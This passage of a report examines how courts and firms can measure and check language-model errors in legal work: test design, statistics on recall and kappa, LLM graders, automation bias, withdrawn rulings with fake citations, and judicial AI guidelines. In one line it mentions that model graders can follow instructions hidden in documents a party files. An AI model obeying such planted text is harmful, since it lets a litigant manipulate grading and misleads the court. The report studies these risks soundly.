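1. Draw cases at random from those the model will handle. People who pick cases by hand tend to choose famous or clear ones.
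2. Have two lawyers label every case independently, using the model's written definitions but without seeing its answers.
3. Record how often the lawyers agreed, then have them settle their differences, with a third lawyer deciding if necessary.
4. Run the model with the prompt and settings it will have in real use, and count each kind of error separately.
5. Compare the counts with limits chosen in advance.
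6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the search tool or the type of case.

The sample should leave out any case used while writing the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the study of the Polish appeal board's qualifying exam, tried several retrieval systems on 249 questions from earlier exams and chose the one that did best. GPT-4.1 with that system answered 88.4% of those questions correctly, but only 74% of the 50 questions in the 2025 exam. A simpler system that the study had rejected would have scored 84% on the 2025 exam. The exams differed in difficulty, and the ten-point gap between the two systems is only five answers, but the score on the old questions still predicted the 2025 score poorly.

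One lawyer's labels are a weak standard. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a single professor's grades scored 0.58 and the average of all 17 scored 0.96. By the standard formula connecting these figures, the average of two professors would score about 0.73. Lawyers probably agree more about whether a court overruled a case than about the quality of an essay, but they should still label cases separately, because graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen.

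Even careful reference labels can be wrong. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a 43-page appendix that Justice Stephen Breyer attached to a 2010 dissent, listing federal officials whom the law protects from removal without cause. STARA, a research system from Ho's lab, found 93% of the listed heads of agencies in under an hour. It also found at least eight more who plausibly met Breyer's criteria, including one whose protection the Supreme Court later struck down. A tester who treated the appendix as a complete answer key would have counted these additions as errors.

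Lawyers should recheck a label when the model disagrees with it. But if they recheck only those labels, the model's score can only go up, because nobody revisits the cases where the model and the lawyers made the same mistake. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels on which they and the model agree.

### Why 96.6% accuracy can mislead

Suppose a firm has 1,000 opinions, 50 of which later courts have overruled, and asks a model to flag those 50. The model flags 70% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950 (its false-positive rate).

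| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Still good law | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 opinions, 50 have been overruled. The model flags 54 opinions, but 19 of those flags are wrong, and it misses 15 of the overruled opinions. It correctly flags 35 opinions and correctly leaves 931 unflagged, so its accuracy is (35 + 931) ÷ 1,000 = 96.6%, compared with 95% for a program that never flagged anything.

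Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model flags 5.4% of the opinions as overruled, and the lawyers' labels mark 5%. If the flags and labels were independent, they would agree on "overruled" for 0.054 × 0.05 = 0.27% of opinions and on "good law" for 0.946 × 0.95 = 89.87%. Chance agreement is therefore about 90.1%, and kappa is (0.966 − 0.901) ÷ (1 − 0.901), or about 0.66, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

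Kappa is a better summary than accuracy here, but it weights a missed overruling and a false alarm equally. It is also unstable when a label is rare. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people label texts from 14 political-science studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the three agreed more than 85% of the time, but their score on a measure similar to kappa was below 0.45. With 100 texts per study, changing one label could move that score a lot. A tester should report the full table of counts alongside any summary score.

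The total of 54 is close to the true number of overruled precedents only by luck, because the false alarms roughly offset the misses. They no longer do when a researcher compares two periods with different rates of overruling. Suppose later courts overruled 100 of 1,000 opinions from one period and 20 of 1,000 from the next. The model would flag 88 from the first period (70 correctly and 18 wrongly) and about 34 from the second (14 correctly and 20 wrongly). The researcher would report a fall of just over 60%, although the true number fell by 80%.

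The model's errors could also create a false trend. Suppose it found 80% of overruled opinions from recent decades but only 35% from the nineteenth century. If each group contained 50 overruled opinions, the model would flag 59 opinions in the recent group and about 37 in the older one, including false flags. GPT-5's accuracy varied roughly that much with the age of the opinion in the Supreme Court test by Zhang and colleagues.

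A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.054 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.05, which is right. But the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. A model with a false-positive rate of 5.4% would flag 54 of the 1,000 opinions even if no court had overruled any of them.

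The correction doesn't help a lawyer who needs to rely on one opinion, because it doesn't identify which flags are wrong. About one flag in three is a false alarm, and 15 of the 946 unflagged opinions, or 1.6%, are no longer good law. At that rate, a lawyer who cites 20 unflagged opinions has about a 27% chance of citing at least one that a court has overruled, if the errors are independent.

### How much a small sample can show

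The 70% recall in this example matches the result in Demir and Canbaz's test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of 30 invalidated precedents. With so few cases, luck could have moved the figure a long way in either direction. A 95% range shows how far, using a method whose ranges include the true rate about 95 times in 100.

| Overruled cases found | Recall in the sample | 95% range for the true recall |
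|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 210 of 300 | 70% | 65% to 75% |

If a model makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would make no errors in 100 cases about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough estimate of how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

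How well a sample measures recall depends on how many overruled cases it contains. If 5% of a firm's precedents are overruled, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten. The Polish board's office had this problem when it tested models on 101 of its past cases, which a researcher had checked by hand. The models had to extract procedural facts, such as the filing date and the fee, and GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 0.973 on the yes-or-no facts. But only 4% of the appeals were late, and the board must reject late appeals without considering their merits. Even a model that caught all four late appeals could have a true recall of about 50%.

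If a random sample contains too few overruled cases, a tester can add more from a citator, but has to keep them separate from the sample. The tester can then use the added cases to measure recall and the random sample to measure false alarms. If the two were mixed into one test of 50 overruled cases and 50 sound ones, the same model would flag 35 overruled cases and one sound one. That would make 97% of its flags correct, compared with 65% in the firm's real files. The added cases may also be easier to detect than average, since a citator's editors had already noticed them.

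The firm should set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model scored. The limits should differ by type of error. The firm might accept that four flags in ten are wrong, but allow the model to miss no more than 5% of overruled cases. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the 5% limit, the model would have to find all of 59 overruled cases in the test, or all but one of 93. Gemini's 21 of 30 is far outside that limit. A severity-weighted score can help the firm choose between models, and counterfactual pairs need their own limit, but neither replaces separate counts of each type of error.

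### Disagreement as a warning

Few firms can afford to have a lawyer read everything, but Arvin's test of holdings suggested that they can start with the cases on which models disagree.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether such cases are difficult for people as well. They gave 13 models the same texts and written definitions as the three people, then recruited five experts in the subjects of two of the studies. For each study, the experts labelled the ten texts on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same yes-or-no label 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, compared with the 50% expected if they had guessed at random.

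There were only 40 texts, and they were political rather than legal. But the same pattern appeared among the three original annotators across all 14 studies. The pattern suggests that when models disagree, the case or the definition is often unclear, and a lawyer should look at both. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague definition, agreement among the three annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the chance-corrected scale. A firm might find that its models disagree about opinions that a court overruled on only one point, and add a label for those opinions.

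Agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy than a check against experts' labels. On the texts where the models agreed most, their labels differed from the experts' about one time in ten. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that had it were often outvoted.

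*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. Comparing the models' answers cannot reveal these errors. If three models were each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in 0.1% of cases. But if half of each model's errors came from passages that mislead all three, such as a losing argument that reads like a ruling, they would be wrong together in at least 5% of cases.

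Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more errors in common, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

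A firm should therefore review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, because without the sample it can't estimate how often the models agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the models disagree on 120 of 1,000 opinions. A lawyer reads those 120, plus 100 chosen at random from the remaining 880. If the 100 contain no errors, the true error rate among the 880 could still be near 3%, or about 26 opinions.

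### Whether one model can grade another

Labels such as "overruled" are easy to score once lawyers have agreed on the correct ones. Summaries and draft judgments are harder to score because good ones can be worded differently, so a lawyer has to read each one. Many researchers now use another model to score them instead, but two studies of this practice reached very different results.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. To check the models used as graders, the researchers had three legal experts, all co-authors, independently score 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10 against the professors' own solutions. The experts' scores differed by about two points on average. Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) then scored the same answers, and the researchers kept the lowest of the three scores for each answer.

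They tested whether this combined grader could stand in for an expert by leaving out one of the three experts at a time, then comparing the grader's scores and that expert's scores with the average of the other two. The grader was closer to the average than the omitted expert on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert they left out, so it passed.

Because the experts disagreed with one another, it was fairly easy for a program to come closer than one expert to the average of two others. A program that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have done so about 51% of the time, although it would have failed the statistical test. The combined grader did so 71% of the time. It was clearly doing more than guessing, but this result does not show that each of its scores was right.

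In the Polish study, the official examining committee marked three model-written judgments, and GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total | Committee's score for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's score for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
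| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed. It also rated Bielik's judgment, which the committee considered barely coherent, almost the same as the other two. The two sets of marks were similar only for style and language, which counted for 10 points.

GPT-4o's lenient grading explains part of this. Fan and colleagues found that, on its own, it gave 1.19 points out of 10 more than the experts did, the largest excess of the four models they compared. Keeping the lowest of three scores corrects for that, but the Polish team used GPT-4o alone. Even so, 1.19 points out of 10 is about 12 out of 100, much less than the gaps of 51, 60 and 77 points in Poland. Favouritism towards its own family of models doesn't explain the gaps either, because GPT-4o gave Claude the highest mark.

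The task probably matters more. In the Zurich test, both the experts and the models scored how much of a professor's solution an answer reproduced, usually for a single exam question. Two lawyers had tested the grading instructions and revised them until satisfied with the scores. The Polish committee had to decide whether a whole judgment applied the right provisions to the facts and whether its reasoning was coherent. GPT-4o had the correct analysis available but gave high marks to text that looked like a judgment. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens, but the marks for legal provisions were too far off for small differences of opinion to explain.

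Later studies also suggest that a grader validated on one kind of text may fail on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German case solutions, GPT-5.4-mini's average mark almost exactly matched that of human reviewers, with a kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution passed. Measured against one expert's marks, the grader could stand in for a human reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by models, which are the kind a court would need to check. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, 2026) tested 27 models on grading German law exams. The best agreement with experts, on a form of kappa, was 0.91 in public law but 0.60 in criminal law.

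It also matters whether a grader tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. It rejected correct answers in 10.8% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 0.9%. A grader that strict wastes some of a lawyer's time by sending back sound work, but one as lenient as GPT-4o in the Polish study would let bad drafts through without anyone reading them.

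After reviewing the field, Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using language models as graders to give students feedback and to compare models, but only to assist an examiner when a grade counts. The best-supported way to improve a grader is to give it criteria written for the particular task. None of the legal graders in the review had been tested on defensible answers that differ from the model solution, though such answers are common in law. Graders can also favour long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading, which is a particular danger if a court uses one on documents that a party has filed.

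A court could use a language model to grade output when choosing between prompts, once its lawyers have marked a sample of the same kind of output and found that the model's marks are close to theirs. The error rate the court relies on should still come from the lawyers' marks.

### Retesting, and a safe place to test

A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The firm's measured recall then describes a model it no longer uses. The firm should run the new version on the same cases and compare the answers case by case, because two versions with the same recall can miss different cases. Lawyers who have learned to double-check the old version's weak points may then look in the wrong places. The firm also needs some new cases each time, since a prompt adjusted to suit the old sample will score too well on it.

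Judges have had few good places to measure a model's error rate. They can avoid the leading models, try them through personal accounts, or rely on the AI tools in their legal databases. Ho and Martin propose a "playground" run by the US judiciary, where judges and clerks could put the same research question to several models and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. It would start with public records only. Contracts would forbid suppliers to keep the courts' data or train on it, and require them to give notice of material changes to a model. The system would record which model and version produced each answer.

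They also want contracts to limit a supplier's ability to treat judges differently from other customers. Their example is Uber, which identified regulators and showed them a false version of its app with cars that never came. A court that tested a special version of a product would learn little about the version lawyers use.

Stanford already runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 students and staff. It has one or two full-time engineers, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. The playground would also let judges see how a model reached its answer. When Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 analyse 88,800 public comments on a federal rule change, it produced a useful memo in 18 minutes, but only its search record showed that it had opened just the top ten results of each search.

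Trying out models in this way would teach judges what kinds of error to expect, but to measure an error rate, somebody has to label the cases. The Zurich experts needed about ten hours each for 50 answers, so at that pace two lawyers would spend a total of about 80 hours on a sample of 200. Few courts could spare that time after every model update, but courts that apply the same law could share one labelled sample and keep part of it secret from suppliers.

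## Review by judges, lawyers and people without legal training

A model's error rate doesn't show how many of its errors a reader will catch. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases found errors that the judges' chambers had missed.

### Two US rulings withdrawn in July 2025

Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi about the errors in their rulings. The table draws on those letters and on the replies that Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) sent through the federal courts' administrative office two weeks later.

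| | *In re CorMedix* (New Jersey) | *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (Mississippi) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the ruling | 30 June | 20 July |
| Who used AI | A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research | A law clerk used Perplexity to help draft the order from public documents in the case |
| Errors | Invented quotations, and cases with their outcomes misstated | People who were not parties, a misquoted statute, and statements from four people who appear nowhere in the case |
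| Who found them | The defendants' lawyers, after 22 days | The defendants' lawyers, after two days |
| What the judge changed | Put an existing ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review of drafts | Had a second clerk review every draft, and had cited cases printed and attached |

Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and that in each case an early draft had reached the public docket by mistake. If so, neither incident shows whether the normal review would have caught the errors. A court could make this mistake less likely by requiring whoever posts a ruling to confirm who checked it.

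Neals had already told staff orally not to use generative AI, and the intern used it without telling anyone. A written ban is clearer, but it still depends on people admitting what they used. Checking every citation and quotation works even when the judge does not know that AI was used.

Checking the draft against Wingate's printed cases will expose an invented authority or quotation. That check would not have caught the four people whose statements were missing from the file, because that error concerned the evidence. To catch it, the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the documents in the case.

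### False authorities in India and California

In August 2025, a trial judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report on a disputed property. *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Amount to Misconduct, Not Mere Error* (Kanoi, 2026) reports that the judge cited four precedents that did not exist. When the defendants challenged her order, she told the High Court that an AI tool had generated the citations and that she had included them in good faith.

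In SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents*, one of the citations is dated 1071, almost nine centuries before India had a Supreme Court. A reader without legal training could have spotted this error, unless it is the website's own misprint.

The High Court let the order stand, holding that false citations do not automatically invalidate an order that applies the right legal principles, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won't Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. India's Supreme Court took a harsher view in February 2026. DW reports that the court called a ruling built on invented citations "misconduct", not simply an error in reaching a decision.

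Michael Wilner, a retired US judge handling a dispute over documents in an insurance case, caught false citations before they reached a ruling. He described what happened in an order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). The plaintiff's brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked up its authorities to learn more and could not confirm two of them.

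Wilner emailed the lawyers, who sent a revised brief the same day without those two citations. About half a dozen other AI errors remained, which he found only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves. About nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way. He wrote that he had come close to putting the false material in a judicial order.

His first check found two bad citations because he was curious enough to open the cases, but he initially asked the lawyers about only those two. A false citation is a reason to check all the others, since the same tool or person probably produced them.

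### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Court incidents can't show how common it is, but researchers can measure it by giving people AI answers that are known to be wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which did not test legal work, compared people who had different kinds of AI help with people who had none. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict had less than half the odds of answering correctly that people working alone had (e^−0.768 ≈ 0.46). When the AI's verdict was hidden, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that reviewers should see the evidence before the AI's conclusion, though hiding the verdict may not remove the whole effect.

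*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct legal test. A court can give a default judgment when a defendant does not respond. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to find a mistake. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had given default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

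The researchers built a tool on GPT-4.1 that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company suing has proved that it owns the debt. For each requirement, the tool recommends an answer and quotes the documents that support it. A program first confirms that the quoted words are in the file.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the tool. With the tool, average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the average time per requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 37. The table shows the results by kind of defect. Its counts were calculated from the percentages the researchers published.

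| Defect | Defective cases caught without the tool | Caught with the tool | Sound cases accepted, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim should fail | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 82% → 91% |
| The amount should be lower | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 93% → 91% |
| The company must correct its papers | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 69% → 82% |

The tool clearly reduced false alarms and seems to have helped students notice excessive amounts. But it helped them catch only one more of the claims that should have failed. A court that cares most about those claims has little evidence from this trial that the tool finds them.

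Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they showed some automation bias, accepting wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The benefit of the correct recommendations outweighed this harm. Students with the tool were more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, though only by one to three percentage points.

The output of this task is unusually easy for people to check, because they can compare a date or a balance with the quoted page in seconds. A quotation from a judgment is harder to check because the reader must also decide whether the court was stating a binding rule. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, whereas the court's lawyers average about four minutes and have no standard checklist.

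### Trials of assisted legal work

Most trials have measured how well and how fast people work, rather than how many AI errors they let through. An early study, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), found larger benefits from OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students took part, and both tools improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments. Where productivity gains were statistically significant, they ranged from 50% to 130%. Vincent AI did not increase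 the number of hallucinations.

The kind of AI assistance also affects how useful it is. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students different kinds of AI assistance with legal complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary of the results, highlighting relevant passages cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the document itself, so they have no separate summary to check against it.

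In the largest trial, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes, and training in how to use it and verify its answers. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third received only the general course.

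Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, or about 1,850 cases a year per district. Appeals fell slightly. The special training also led judges to use language models more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify.

Fewer appeals are encouraging but weak evidence that the judges caught JudgeGPT's errors, because a mistake shows up in those figures only if the losing party notices it and can afford to appeal. The researchers also used GPT to compare the judges' writing before and after the trial, and the comparisons showed a slight improvement. GPT's assessments matched a pooled assessment by two lawyers 71% of the time, close to the lawyers' 73% agreement with each other. But comparing the clarity and reasoning of two rulings does not establish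 whether their citations are correct.

The models in these trials now have newer versions, which may make fewer errors. But readers who rarely find an error may also stop checking for them.

### Readers without legal training

People without a lawyer have to do this checking themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for a real legal problem. Only 17.3% of the posters reported checking the advice independently, for example against an official source or with a professional. Separately, about 20% asked other Reddit users to assess it before acting.

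Even some of that checking was weak. Fifteen people compared answers from several models, which does not reveal mistakes that the models share. The usefulness of asking other users depended heavily on the forum. In legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but posts averaged only 2.5 replies. Posts in technology forums averaged 38.4 replies, of which 11% were substantive.

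The true rate of checking may be higher, because people can check an answer without mentioning it. Reddit users who post about AI are also probably not typical of AI users. Favourable stories outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, but people may prefer to share successes, and someone who lost a valid claim through bad advice may never learn that the advice was wrong.

AI legal advice can be very good. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which law professors wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then rated answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI system had written them. They rated the AI answers about as highly as those of the best professor. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, such advice may be much better than none. But a client's account of a dispute is usually less complete than a professor's question, so the advice a client gets may be worse.

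Owens and colleagues also cite work by Schneiders and colleagues (2025) suggesting that laypeople sometimes prefer AI advice to a professional's. That makes it important for people to know which parts of an answer they can check themselves.

| Question | What a layperson can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Search a public database for its name and citation | Whether it is relevant |
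| Are the quoted words in it? | Search the judgment for them | Whether the court was describing a party's argument |
| Are the dates, names and addresses right? | Compare them with the judgment or the court's website | Whether a deadline has an exception |
| Does the decision bind the court? | Look up which court gave it | Whether the point was part of the holding |
| Does the holding decide this dispute? | Seek legal help | Usually everything, without that help |
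| Is there a case on the other side? | Seek legal help | Usually everything, without that help |

Simple checks can prevent harm. One Reddit user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant after relying on a court address that an AI had invented. Checking the court's website would have revealed the error.

Checking that a case exists and that a quotation is accurate can give people without legal training false confidence. Suppose a language model quotes the sentence "A customer who signs a contract accepts its plain words" from *Hale v Dunmore Storage* to a storage customer in Westmark. The customer finds the sentence in the judgment and gives up their claim, even though Ms Hale won a similar one. The customer could instead take the page to a free legal advice service and ask whether the court agreed with that sentence, which would take an adviser far less time to answer than reviewing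 the whole dispute.

### An order of review

Judges and lawyers can check everything in that table, but the order of their checks may affect what they notice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of anchoring and confirmation bias in jurors and professional judges. Anchoring pulls later judgements towards an initial figure or suggestion, and confirmation bias favours evidence for an existing belief. A judge who reads a fluent draft before the cases may look at the cases only to confirm it.

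1. **Form a view first.** The judge reads the parties' arguments and the main documents, then writes down a provisional answer and the points it depends on.
2. **Open the cited passages.** The judge works from a bare list of the model's citations, without its conclusions, and reads enough around each passage to see whose view it gives.
3. **Search for contrary authority.** The judge or a clerk looks for decisions against both the provisional answer and the model's citations, and checks the important cases in a citator.
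4. **Read the draft.** The judge compares it with the notes and resolves every difference by going back to the sources.

The third step matters partly because the first can also anchor the judge. A judge who has written down that the customer should win may be slow to notice a case that favours the storage company.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports on a trial with about 100 law students. Students who used AI to combine legal sources into a memo did that task 50% to 70% better than students who worked without it. They also did better on the next task, when nobody could use AI, so starting with AI seems to have helped them understand the law.

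In the last task, all the students used AI to revise their own analysis. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had only 20 minutes for the revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on an early version of the study.

A clerk facing an unfamiliar area of law might therefore reasonably use a model to organise the sources before forming a view, provided that the model does not propose who should win. Unlike a clerk, though, the students could not be missing an important case, because the researchers had supplied all five sources. None of these trials tested the four steps in this order, so the evidence for the steps is indirect.

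### Whether checking removes the saving

If a judge has to read everything anyway, whether a model saves time depends on how much faster it is to check an answer than to find one. Suppose a clerk would need 12 hours to research and write a ruling without AI, and a model produces a draft with 20 citations. The times below are invented.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the parties' papers and write a provisional view | 2 hours |
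| Open 20 cited passages, at 6 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Read in full the three decisions that matter most | 1.5 hours |
| Search for contrary authority | 1.5 hours |
| Read and correct the draft | 1 hour |
| Total | 8 hours |

The clerk saves four hours. If all 20 cases needed a full reading at half an hour each, the total would be 14.5 hours, and starting without the model would have been quicker. Skipping the provisional view and the search for contrary authority would raise the saving to 7.5 hours. But those steps are the most likely to reveal a missing argument or precedent, and the finished draft would not show that the clerk had skipped them.

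The Los Angeles trial fits this pattern. The tool cut the time spent on four requirements that involved searching many pages for particular facts by 30% to 34%. It cut the time spent on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, by 18%, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas expects a much larger time saving. After writing a 130-page ruling, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact for the same case. He estimated that a validated draft could have been ready in two months instead of ten, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). He already knew the evidence and could judge the draft quickly, so a judge new to the case would need longer.

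Some courts do not have time to check everything, with or without AI. The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes about 2,000 hours. The researchers' annotators averaged 14 minutes a case, and at that rate the total would be about 7,000 hours. In such a court, a tool that points a hurried reviewer to the right page could improve decisions even if nobody checks everything. But the court would have to use some of the time it saves to check the claims most likely to fail.

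## What court rules allow and require

Checking a model's output takes time, and a busy court may skip the check unless a rule requires it. Courts in several countries have written rules on AI, which generally hold the judge responsible for the result. The rules differ more on which tasks a model may do, how people must check its output, what the parties learn about it and what record the court keeps.

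### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance for judges lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling email as potentially useful tasks for AI. It advises against using AI for legal analysis or for finding law that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges may still use AI to remind themselves of law they already know, if they check the answer against an authoritative source.

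One of its firmest rules is that judges "must always read the underlying documents". The rule is mainly about evidence, but it would work just as well for summaries of precedents. A judge who has read the Korean mental-capacity decision will probably notice if a summary leaves out the Supreme Court's reasons, an omission that can't be found by checking only what the summary states.

On 9 October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It guides the senior judges and officials who choose and introduce AI tools. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group must assess the legal, ethical and security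 issues before any new product or use can go ahead.

The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK and have web access disabled. These restrictions protect confidential files, but a model without web access can't find last week's decision unless the court connects it to a legal database. Such a tool is better suited to the summaries and chronologies that the judiciary has tested in pilots than to legal research.

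Judges in England and Wales do not generally have to describe the research behind a judgment, so the 2025 guidance does not require them to disclose AI use. To protect confidentiality, it also tells them to turn off chat history in public chatbots where they can, so that the company permanently deletes the conversations after 30 days. If a party later asked how a false statement got into a judgment, the record of what the judge asked the chatbot might no longer exist. An approved tool could avoid this problem by keeping its own log.

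### Quebec

In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that did not exist. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment includes fake decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode made the courts' work on rules more urgent.

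On 31 August, the heads of Quebec's courts signed joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The document describes them as recommendations, but it states that judges must not use AI if its purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts, decide which facts are relevant or formulate the reasons for a decision.

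A judge may consider using AI to do administrative work, compile a chronology of facts the judge has already identified, write a purely descriptive summary, or search a specific document. AI may also correct or translate text the judge has written, unless that text is a draft judgment. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) describes a pilot with looser limits, in which about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not to make decisions.

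The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which reports what someone said or wrote, from normative selection, which decides what is relevant, decisive or credible. A model could list the statements in *Hale v Dunmore Storage* and name the speaker of each, but only the judge could decide which of them mattered. The distinction works for a complete list but is much harder to apply to a one-page summary of a 40-page judgment, because shortening a text that much requires deciding what is relevant.

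The rule on checking is clearer. The judge must verify everything the model generates against the recording, transcript, document or original decision. That check would have exposed an invented Supreme Court case whether a model, a clerk or a party's lawyer had put it in the draft.

Judges have no duty to tell the parties about AI use. An optional checklist covers whether the judge formed a view before consulting the model and kept a record of that earlier thinking. Such a record would help show whether the model influenced the judge, but it would not preserve the prompt or the answer.

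Quebec's judicial AI guidelines list possible uses and describe how to check the results. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger is therefore a little unfair when he objects, in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), that they list prohibitions without explaining proper use. But the guidelines give no worked examples, and a judge who wants a summary needs an example to see where description ends.

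### The United States

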